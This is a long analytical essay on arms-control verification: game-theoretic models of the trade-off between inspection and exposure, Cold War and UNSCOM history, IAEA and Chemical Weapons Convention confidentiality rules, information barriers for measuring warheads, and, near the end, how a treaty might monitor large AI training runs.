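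Without a deal, the host arms, because a state with the weapon can demand a bigger share. It also keeps the monitor out, because openness would hurt it in a fight. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that the host isn't trying to hide the programme, since in this situation the monitor already knows that the host will arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of a hidden weapon, as the United States found out too late in Iraq.

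In a deal, the monitor offers the host a bigger share in return for staying unarmed, for as long as it finds no cheating. This works only if the monitor is likely enough to catch cheating that the host won't risk it. The host must also lose so little security by opening up that the monitor would still rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. The same amount of access can be too little to deter cheating and still expose the host too much, and then no deal is possible.

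### When satellites and spies are enough

If the monitor can see enough with national technical means, the host does not need to admit anyone. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal without inspections is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with one now | 0.9 |
| λ | the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.1 |
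| τ | the chance that the monitor detects one period of secret work | to be found |
| S | what the two sides together save by having a deal | 1 |
| k | what one period of secret work costs the host | 0.2 |
| W − V | how much better off the host is with the weapon (W) than after getting caught (V) | 4 or 8 |

The left side is what a cheating host stands to lose. The host loses its reward if the work succeeds, because the weapon then becomes public, and also if the work fails and the monitor notices the attempt. The right side is what the host stands to gain, which is the chance of success times the value of the weapon, minus the cost of trying.

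Coe and Vaynman do not put numbers in the formula, so the table uses made-up ones to show how it behaves. When the weapon is worth 4 to the host, the right side is 0.16, and the monitor needs a detection chance of about 0.09 per period. When the weapon is worth 8, the right side rises to 0.52, and the monitor needs a detection chance of about 0.53, which is about six times as high. A host that kept working until it succeeded or was caught would be caught about 44 per cent of the time in the first case and 83 per cent in the second.

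Inspectors also need a better chance of detecting cheating when a weapon can be built faster. For a weapon worth 4, doubling each period's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the necessary detection chance from 0.09 to 0.47. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a secret bomb changes more when the other side has none. They also expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are easy to distinguish from civilian products.

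### When the monitor needs access

Suppose the weapon is worth 8 and satellites give a detection chance of only 0.3. A deal requires a chance of at least 0.53, so the host would have to admit inspectors, who might raise it to 0.9. Coe and Vaynman show that if the inspectors learned nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring side would detect a violation as soon as it began and would be no worse off than if there had never been a deal, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime.

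Real inspectors do learn other things, so a deal that relies on them has to meet a further condition. If X is what a war would be worth to the monitor after the host has opened up, the condition is

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value the two states can divide between them, now and in the future, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left side adds together what each could get by abandoning the arrangement. The monitor could attack using what its inspectors had found, and the host could expel the inspectors and start to arm. The 1 stands for the current period, which the two have already settled.

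Let the host's position be worth 1 without a deal and 9 with the weapon, and let a war be worth 8 to a monitor that has never had access. As in the earlier example, the weapon is worth 8 and a war would waste 1 of the 10. If access raises the value of war to the monitor from 8 to 8.3, the left side comes to 9.89, and a deal is still possible. If access raises it to 8.5, the left side is 10.07, and no division of the 10 satisfies both states, even though the inspectors would catch a cheat nine times out of ten.

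In this example, a gain of about 6 per cent in the monitor's military prospects is enough to make the deal fail. The threshold changes with the numbers, but the condition does not include τ, the chance of detection, so more accurate inspectors cannot save the deal. The monitor would have to promise not to use what it had learned, and the host has no reason to believe such a promise.

The model assumes that the monitor never raises a false alarm and that inspections cost nothing, and both assumptions favour a deal. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but a high rate would make deals harder because honest hosts would sometimes be punished. In their version of the model where both states can arm and inspect, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent an agreement.

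### Battleships, aircraft and an empty cupboard

Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each side could see for itself. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore had no inspections.

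Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and any country with conscription had a reserve of trained men. Inspections could have dealt with this, as Britain and France knew from the intrusive supervision they had imposed on Germany after 1918. But Britain did not want inspectors in its own arsenals, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried about France seeing this, as well as enemies. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against Germany, and France would value that promise less if its inspectors saw how little Britain had.

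The case supports the theory, although in the model the monitor learns how to fight the host, whereas Britain feared that an ally would learn the host was bluffing. The Americans had a more conventional worry, that Japanese inspectors would find out too much about the defences of the Philippines.

### The Cold War negotiations

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA considered what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's forces. It warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". It expected the United States to gain more general collateral information, because Soviet society was so closed, but thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from a close look at American atomic research. It recommended limiting the inspections.

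The Soviet Union usually refused arms inspections. It rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights as a cover for spying. In 1959 it told the UN that information from inspections could be used against a country that had not yet finished disarming. The same year it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they endangered no Soviet military secrets. This suggests that it objected to what inspectors would see rather than to inspection itself.

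In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union because earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. By 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. An American government paper of 1963 attributed the Soviet resistance mainly to fear that inspectors would bring home targeting information, and also to the Soviet leaders' dislike of any outside authority on their territory. The trade-off between verification and exposure explains why the two sides were haggling, but it is hard to believe that four more visits a year would have exposed enough to decide the matter, so other motives probably counted as well.

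Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from pairs of negotiations in which one failed and a similar one succeeded. In 1964 the Americans proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers on each side, with inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately admitted that they didn't want Soviet inspectors near their warheads either. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, a similar agreement without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the new spy satellites, which could see the launchers the treaty limited but not the missiles inside them.

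*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the same change differently. In 1962 American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for spacecraft and missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known pads, so the Americans could tell them apart. In the model's terms, τ rose in both accounts until a deal without inspections became possible, but the explanation is better satellites in one and easier targets in the other. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to refuse in 1964. A freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States, as Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote.

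The other pair consists of two rounds of talks on medium-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could hide from satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and Washington slowly realised that it could not accept its own proposal, which would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that made stealth aircraft and radars. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let them into the Kellogg's cereal plant too. The CIA suggested having no inspections. In the second round, the Americans asked for permanent access to a single Soviet factory and designed an X-ray device that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the details of permitted ones. The result was the INF Treaty of 1987, under which Americans came to live at the factory in Votkinsk.

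The Soviet position also changed, even though inspections were as revealing as before. In August 1986 the head of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Akhromeev, told the Politburo that foreign inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had been mostly an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take this to mean that Soviet leaders had come to see the trade-off as mild. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, conclude more broadly that a government's idea of how much secrecy it needs can change. A host that cites national security may only be protecting the reputation of its generals.

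Governments' public statements did not reliably show what they feared. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. Coe and Vaynman therefore rely on internal papers where they can, which gives them much better evidence for American views than for Soviet ones.

### Tools and technologies that change the trade-off

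In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman identifies three things that determine how new technology affects the trade-off. One is how much a state can see without the other side's help. Better satellites make agreements easier, because using their pictures to check a treaty doesn't expose the host any further.

Another is demonstrable control, her term for whether the monitor can limit what a tool collects and prove to the host that it has done so. Human inspectors do badly on this. The host can decide where they go and how long they stay, but it can't control where they look or make them forget what they saw, even if it confiscates their notes. She reports that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included people collecting intelligence, which both sides quietly tolerated. A fixed camera does better, because the two sides can agree on its resolution and where it points.

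To prove what a tool can do, the monitor may have to reveal how it works, so hosts often accept old, familiar equipment more easily than the best available. Surveillance drones are a bad choice for agreed inspections because they can easily change course. Vaynman expects AI to have a similar problem, since states keep their systems secret and even the developers cannot fully explain them. Controlling what a tool collects doesn't protect the host when the compliance information is itself dangerous, as a list of its bases would be.

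Vaynman's third factor is concealment. When a host gets better at hiding violations, the monitor demands more access and agreement becomes harder, but a host that gets better at protecting secrets unrelated to the treaty can safely grant more access. Most new concealment methods probably help with both, so she doubts that anyone can predict the net effect.

Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. When the uses are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs more inspection. When a technology is widely used, each inspection is more dangerous for the host, because inspectors also see many other things. To check that a civilian drone factory is not building armed drones, for example, they might have to see designs for power systems that competitors would like to copy. They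 would also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe say a technology with both properties falls into a "dead zone" where agreements almost never happen. They put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology in this group. The only exception they found is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but has serious verification problems. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban could not be verified and that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much about military and civilian systems.

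Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept apart from everything else, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states accepted IAEA inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the agency's inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not mention wider military risks. The argument is weaker for a state that expects an attack on the nuclear plants themselves, as Iran had reason to. Chemicals fall in between because they have few military uses but a huge civilian industry, which pressed for limits on inspection to protect its trade secrets.

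Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, which are not themselves weapons. They say that most of the technologies they excluded would have fallen in the dead zone and that no treaty limits them. But they say including them would have overstated the support for their theory, because states have had little reason to limit such technologies. An AI treaty would have to deal with such chips.

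Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by telling the monitor only whether the host is complying. The host would have to trust the third party not to leak, and the monitor would have to trust it to report cheating. They cite UNSCOM as an example of the danger of leaks. They also use the trade-off to defend the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran against critics who thought it weak because it provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. They argue that access to the bases might have given the United States targeting information, and that Iran would probably not have accepted it.

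### Domestic politics and the search for advantage

Some scholars blame the scarcity of agreements on domestic politics rather than the trade-off, especially on hawks who insist that the other side will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are a problem only because inspections are dangerous to the host. If inspections were harmless, each government could accept as many as the other side's most suspicious politicians demanded, which would answer the hawks' objection.

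This assumes that the hawks really are worried about cheating. More inspectors will not satisfy a politician who opposes any agreement with an enemy. The Soviet debate of 1986 also makes the two explanations hard to separate. The marshals described a threat to their own standing as a threat to the country, and the trade-off became "mild" when Gorbachev's side won the argument, so domestic politics helped determine what counted as a security risk.

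Other scholars think that states avoid arms control because they want to be ahead. The historian James Cameron, for example, argues that American beliefs about nuclear superiority affected how willing Washington was to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer a deal that gives it the advantage it would have won in an arms race, because the deal would cost less.

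But the weaker state would have to accept in advance that it would lose. This is not a problem in the model, because both sides know how strong each would be after arming. In reality, each may expect to win, and their combined demands could then exceed what there is to divide, even if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. Both the trade-off and overconfidence can prevent agreements, and Coe and Vaynman's cases cannot show how often overconfidence would have prevented them anyway.

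Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives domestic politics a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes others less sure what it wants. States that had been certain their rival would cheat then have a reason to risk an agreement, if they get strong monitoring. She points to 1987, when Soviet leaders were studying Reagan's political troubles at home and American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere.

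The book still treats the exposure of military weaknesses as a drawback of inspection, and quotes George Shultz, the American secretary of state, weighing it in 1988. But the book is hard to reconcile with the earlier model, in which good enough monitoring makes a rival's intentions irrelevant. If Vaynman is right, political change in a rival state might lead a government to accept inspections it had refused a few years earlier, even though the inspectors would see the same things.

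## Rules that limit what inspectors learn

Nobody has yet built the third party that Coe and Vaynman imagine, which would tell a monitor only whether the host is complying. Inspectorates have instead adopted rules about whom inspectors work for, what they may look at and who may read their findings. UNSCOM is a hard test for these rules, because reporters and former inspectors have described how information left it.

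### Inspectors on the UN payroll

The UN panel that proposed tougher monitoring of Iraq in March 1999 also advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments wherever it could. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from the inspection bodies themselves, UNSCOM and the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association. That December the Security Council adopted the advice for UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. The resolution, reprinted in Arms Control Today's *UN Resolution 1284* (1999), makes UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them.

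Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman and wrote its organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published that April. Under the plan, the UN would pay the staff. Short-term specialists would come from a roster, train with UNMOVIC before joining an inspection and work under a UN contract. Experts whose governments still paid them could join only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval.

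At UNSCOM, Ritter had planned the most sensitive operations while the Pentagon paid his salary and Washington decided every six months whether he could stay. Blix's rules would have removed both forms of influence. But the promise of independence was not new. In Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000), Ekeus said that UNSCOM's people had signed contracts with exactly the same obligations as other UN field staff, and he rejected the idea that UNMOVIC was more of a UN operation. If Ritter is right, those people went home and briefed their governments anyway. The roster left a similar gap, since a specialist from a national laboratory would presumably return to that laboratory after a few weeks in Iraq. Blix said he would throw out anyone he found working for another agency, but that rule would work only if he could detect them.

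The plan also put UNMOVIC's own technical division in charge of installing and maintaining equipment. That would have made it harder to hide antennas in the camera relays, as Gellman's sources said technicians on loan from the US government had done. But governments could still help supply the equipment, and a supplier can hide a receiver in a device before delivering it.

### Intelligence in one direction

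UNSCOM gave information in return for the intelligence it received. Analysts from four governments debriefed its inspectors at Gateway, and three governments handled its tapes. Under Blix's plan, the flow of intelligence "must be one-way only" and could concern only matters within UNMOVIC's mandate. Only Blix and one other official would receive the tips. That official would judge their value and show sensitive ones only to people Blix had named.

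In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* (2000), Blix explained how UNMOVIC would handle tips from governments. The government that supplied a tip would decide how widely it could be shared inside UNMOVIC and whether inspectors could act on it, since using it might expose the source. UNMOVIC would give nothing in return. Blix had worked this way at the IAEA. He said he had not investigated UNSCOM's practices and did not think he needed to.

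Despite the rule, the plan allowed UNMOVIC to ask a government for clarification and to tell it which subjects were of particular interest. A government learns from such requests what inspectors suspect, as Washington did from UNSCOM's lists of places to photograph. Blix also pointed out that the IAEA's agreements with states make the information those states provide confidential, whereas UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq and reported to the Security Council. The United States and Britain had permanent seats there. Blix relied on the mandate to keep the reports narrow, saying that UNMOVIC's job did not include finding Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns.

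While Blix was in charge, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that his decision to stop inspectors from reporting back to governments was shortsighted. In its example, a government tells inspectors that Iraq has bought a machine, and they report whether they found it and in what condition. The government then knows whether its source is reliable and can send a better tip. It can also prosecute the exporter. The institute said such exchanges had been critical to many of the best inspections of the 1990s, and that sharing information under a controlled procedure differed from using inspectors as spies.

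The institute is right about the difference, but a host has reason to fear even a controlled exchange. If one person gave a government tips about both a secret factory and a military headquarters, feedback on the factory tip also helps the government assess that person as a source on the headquarters. The host cannot see the exchange and has to trust that it stays within the mandate.

Inspectors went back to Iraq in November 2002, and the war ended their work the following March. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2004), Blix said in 2004 that they had made about 700 inspections and had found something at sites suggested by intelligence in only three cases. They found some nuclear documents, some missile engines and several empty chemical warheads. In The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs*, he recalls realising that these tips were the best the governments had. In a two-way exchange, the inspectors would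 have told those governments privately that their sources were poor. But Washington and London already had much of this feedback from Blix's reports to the Security Council, and they invaded anyway.

The one-way rule could reassure Iraq only if Iraq believed it. Blix said he had tried hard to convince the Iraqis, and he called it a valid fear that inspectors might pass on what they saw of conventional weapons and so provide easy targets. He also suggested that the Iraqis knew some of UNSCOM's inspectors had reported to their own authorities about military sites, which left UNMOVIC with a reputation that its own rules could not change.

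UNMOVIC may not have kept governments out of its own offices either. After the war Blix told The Guardian he suspected someone had bugged his UN office and his home in New York. A UN counter-surveillance team had swept both, and he held sensitive conversations in restaurants or on the street. He had no conclusive evidence, only trouble with his home telephone and an odd meeting with John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state, two weeks before the invasion. Wolf showed him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb but would not say how he got them. Blix believed they could only have come from inside UNMOVIC. He thought one of his staff might have handed them over, though he considered this unlikely, or that someone might have broken into the secure fax.

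A leak by an employee would breach Article 100, while an intercepted fax would mean that a government had secretly obtained information the one-way rule denied it. UNMOVIC did protect the information it considered most sensitive, the time and place of the next surprise visit. It never sent this electronically, and couriers carried the instructions to inspectors by hand. This guarded against Iraq learning of visits in advance, but it didn't protect Iraq's secrets from Washington.

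### The host's veto and the agency's files

Iraq could not choose its inspectors. When it ordered the Americans on UNSCOM's staff to leave in the autumn of 1997, the Security Council condemned the order. A state that accepts safeguards voluntarily has more say. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency needs the host's consent before assigning an inspector. If the host objects then or later, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

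The Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives inspectors wider access, limits the time for objecting to an inspector. In the version that thirteen European Union members accepted, reprinted in Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), an inspector counts as approved unless the European side objects within three months.

A veto of this kind would have let Iraq turn away Ritter and anyone it suspected of being a CIA planner. It would probably not have kept out the relay technicians, whose official job was repairing cameras, unless Iraq had rejected all Americans. A host can also use the veto to remove inspectors who know too much about its programme. Iran's removal of some of the most experienced inspectors in 2023 had that effect, whatever the motive.

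The model agreement also allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If the host considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors must be willing to study it on the host's premises and leave it there, as they should have left the pages from Fordow. The agency may not give what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except that staff may see what their duties require and the board may receive specific information to the extent necessary.

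These rules would have made the debriefings at Gateway illegal, but they would not have kept all of the inspectors' findings from the four governments. The board consists of governments, and the agency has to tell it enough to show whether a state is complying. Newspapers regularly obtain the agency's reports on Iran, so much of the information the rule is meant to protect becomes public through the second exception. The Additional Protocol requires the agency to cover confidentiality in its staff's conditions of employment and to have procedures for breaches, but the agency's confidentiality rules cannot bind the board's members in the same way.

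### Covering what inspectors do not need to see

A host can also limit leaks by keeping inspectors from seeing its secrets. Under managed access, the host may cover items, limit what inspectors see and escort them, as long as they can still determine whether it is complying. The Additional Protocol lets a state ask for such arrangements to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must not stop the agency from obtaining credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear work at the site.

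The three grounds do not include ordinary military secrets, but the protocol limits exposure in other ways. If the agency asks to visit a location outside the state's declared nuclear sites, its inspectors start by collecting environmental samples, such as dust, soil or vegetation. A dust sample can reveal traces of uranium without exposing a radar in the next building. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors there only if the samples do not resolve the question. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors nearby or by other means.

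The United States gave itself more generous terms. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the American version excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the United States decide when and where managed access applies. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* includes papers that accompanied the treaty to the Senate. They mention a separate arrangement that lists some, but not all, of the protective measures the government planned to use. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept such inspections at all, but the access it allowed was narrower than what it sought in Iraq, where it wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere.

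The Chemical Weapons Convention has the fullest set of rules, which protect chemical companies as well as armies. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a host take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect secrets, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. The host can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do their job. For challenge inspections, the convention lists options for the host, such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and asking inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. The host may also limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals or their residues are present, so that a company's other chemistry stays private.

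After an inspection, the rules govern the information in the files. The annex requires the OPCW to collect only the minimum information necessary, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires uniform criteria for classifying it and approved procedures for releasing it. The classification system is part of the confidentiality policy that OPCW (1997) issued shortly before inspections began. The OPCW Preparatory Commission drafted rules for a special commission to settle disputes over confidentiality. A member state that accuses the OPCW of leaking its secrets, or those of a company on its territory, can therefore take the dispute to this special commission, whereas Iraq could complain only to the Security Council. But a complaint cannot make leaked information, such as the location of a bunker, secret again.

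Managed access would have reduced what UNSCOM's inspectors saw at the bases of the Special Republican Guard, but it would not have stopped their scanners and antennas from picking up radio traffic, which no cover could hide. The protocol's list of permitted methods would have barred this eavesdropping on the president's bodyguards. The list includes visual observation, sampling and radiation measurement, among others, and any new method needs the board's approval and consultation with the host.

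Managed access lets a host hide a banned secret as easily as an innocent one. When a host drapes a sheet over a machine, the inspectors have to find another way to establish that it is harmless, and the host decides how much help to give. Inspectors looking for a state that cheats need the right to challenge such covers. The Security Council gave UNMOVIC "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" because it expected Iraq to use any exemption it had.

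### Rivals who inspect each other

Under the INF Treaty, each side could retaliate for abuse. While Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors watched a Hercules company factory in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall. Both sides escorted the visiting teams. The host could examine the inspectors' equipment when it arrived and keep out anything that could do more than the inspection required, which helps explain why inspectors carried tape measures and Polaroid cameras.

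The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate the intelligence collectors whom Vaynman describes on each other's teams, because each learned about as much as it gave away and because escorts and equipment rules limited the collectors to what a person can notice on a supervised walk. A hidden antenna would have been harder to tolerate. If the Americans had planted one at Votkinsk, the Soviet Union could have expelled them or planted its own in Utah. The officials who planned the relays in Iraq had no such worry, because Iraq was never going to inspect American sites.

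Reciprocity also produced precise forms of managed access. Under New START, the host covered the warheads on a missile to hide their shapes, but the covers had to let inspectors count the warheads correctly. Inspectors also used radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear really was.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, calls it the last binding transparency framework for US and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

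Mutual inspection is still the usual arrangement between two states. Uppsala University's treaty database, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, lists 99 ways of checking compliance. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) finds that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 from bilateral treaties. In the other 38, which come from treaties with more members, the parties do the inspecting in 53 per cent of cases, a body created by the treaty in 26 per cent, and an existing organisation in 21 per cent.

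Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the same 99 cases and get matching percentages, but they say the cases come from 33 treaties, whereas Chennery and colleagues say 31. Neither page explains the difference. It does not affect the percentages, which are shares of checking arrangements, not of treaties. More importantly, one treaty can produce several arrangements, so the 58 bilateral cases are not 58 separate decisions to trust a rival's inspectors.

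Rivals tend to get a close look at particular items, while institutions get access to wider areas, according to Chennery and colleagues. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as rivals do. An institution therefore learns only a little about each place, but it keeps information about many places in one building. As a result, it is easier to accept as neutral than a rival is, but it is also a better target for a third government's spies.

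Chennery and colleagues also find that institutions carry out nine of the thirteen checks that begin with a challenge, in which one state accuses another. They conclude that an institution's credibility matters most in such disputes. Thirteen is a small number, and a treaty can allow challenges that no state ever makes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request challenge inspections of a suspect backed by a great power.

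### Measuring a warhead without seeing the measurement

Covers fail when inspectors would have to measure the secret itself to verify compliance. New START's inspectors could count warheads under covers because the treaty limited how many there were. Under a treaty on dismantling warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the radiation that proves this also reveals how the warhead is made. An information barrier is equipment designed for this problem. It measures something secret and shows inspectors only a result that both sides have agreed on. The X-ray device at Votkinsk was an early step in this direction.

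Suppose the host says a container holds the plutonium core of a warhead. The inspectors want to know whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is enough of it. The host will not reveal its exact composition or mass, because these would help an expert work out the design. Weapons-grade plutonium is almost entirely plutonium-239, with a little plutonium-240. Plutonium-239 emits gamma rays at about 646 kiloelectronvolts, and plutonium-240 at about 642. A detector beside the container measures both, and a computer in a sealed and shielded case works out the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The two sides have agreed that any ratio below 0.1 passes. In this made-up example, the true ratio is 0.06.

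A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons in bursts, so the rate of bursts shows how much plutonium-240 there is, in this case 0.24 kilograms. Dividing by 0.06, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, gives 4 kilograms of plutonium-239. The total is 4.24 kilograms, above the agreed minimum of 2. The computer compares both results with the limits, switches on two green lights and erases its memory. The inspectors learn that the container passed both tests, but not the ratio or the mass.

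American scientists demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian officials at the Los Alamos laboratory in August 2000, using a real weapon component. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into regular use.

The hardest problem is deciding who builds the box. If the host builds it, a hidden switch could make it show a green light for a container of scrap. If the inspectors build it, a hidden chip could store the readings, and the history of the camera relays gives hosts good reason to worry about that. The box can be tested on plutonium whose composition is not secret, with one sample that should pass and one that should fail. This catches a crude fake but not a switch that someone can operate later. The host will also refuse to let the inspectors take away a box that has measured a real warhead, so they can never examine the one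 whose result they rely on.

One answer is to build several identical boxes and choose among them at random. Suppose the inspectors supply ten, and the host picks five to take apart and one of the other five for the measurement. If a single box has a hidden recorder, the host has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and the chance that this box is used to measure the warhead is only 10 per cent. The inspectors can use the same method on boxes that the host has built. Random selection also addresses a weakness in Iran's check of the IAEA's sample camera after the Karaj attack, since checking the sample could not prove that the other cameras were the same.

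Random choice helps only if the person taking the box apart can recognise the tampering. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and an altered transistor looks like any other. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s. It is simple enough to examine thoroughly, and its makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. Proposed AI versions of information barriers face the same problem with much more complicated machines.

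Even a box that works exactly as intended shows only whether an item passes the tests its designers agreed on. A 3-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass both tests even if it had never been part of a warhead. Inspectors could instead compare each container with a known warhead, but they would first need a warhead they were sure was genuine. An information barrier would also have been little use to UNSCOM, because its inspectors were searching for things Iraq had hidden and could not say in advance what a green light should mean.

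### Which rules would have closed which routes

The table applies these rules to the routes by which information left UNSCOM or could have left it.

| Route | Rules that would have closed or narrowed it | What would have stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on loan brief their own governments | UN contracts and pay; the host's right to refuse individuals | Private conversations, especially after a short contract ends |
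| Four governments debrief teams at Gateway | One-way intelligence; a ban on passing information to states | Reports to the Security Council or the IAEA's board |
| Washington sees the U-2 film first and knows what UNSCOM asked for | The inspectorate's own aircraft and analysts | Requests for help that reveal what inspectors suspect |
| Inspectors record radio traffic, and later the NSA does | A fixed list of methods that the host knows about | Governments' own eavesdropping from outside the inspection |
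| Technicians hide antennas in the camera relays | The inspectorate's own technicians; examination of randomly chosen equipment | Tampering that the examiner cannot recognise |
| Inspectors notice military details during a visit | Escorts, managed access, information barriers | Whatever they must see to judge compliance |
| A government bugs or infiltrates headquarters | Need-to-know access, sweeps for bugs, couriers | Most of it, since the rules do not bind a government that is willing to break them |
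| A government uses accurate reports to choose targets | Collecting and reporting the minimum | The compliance finding itself, including where the weapons plants are |

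## What an inspection of AI development could reveal and how hosts have reacted so far

Most of the rules inspectorates have written protect physical objects, such as warheads under covers or machines behind a sheet. An AI laboratory keeps its most valuable secrets in files, which someone can copy without removing the originals. No treaty yet sends inspectors into AI laboratories. But researchers have drafted rules detailed enough to show what inspectors would need to see, and governments and companies have already reacted to milder kinds of monitoring.

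### A rule on large training runs

Suppose a treaty required hosts to declare every large training run and let inspectors monitor it. A training run is the long computation that uses a mass of data to produce a working AI model, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The treaty would define "large" by compute, the amount of processing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a compute limit as a stand-in for a better rule, such as international approval of a developer's case that its model is safe, because the science of AI safety is still too undeveloped to support such a rule.

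*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI is an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also bans anyone from keeping more computing power than sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone using sixteen unmonitored H100s at full rated speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

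Under the draft treaty, a host reports a training run before starting it and hands over the training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors visit the site and check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both must agree in writing before the run can start. During the run, the treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

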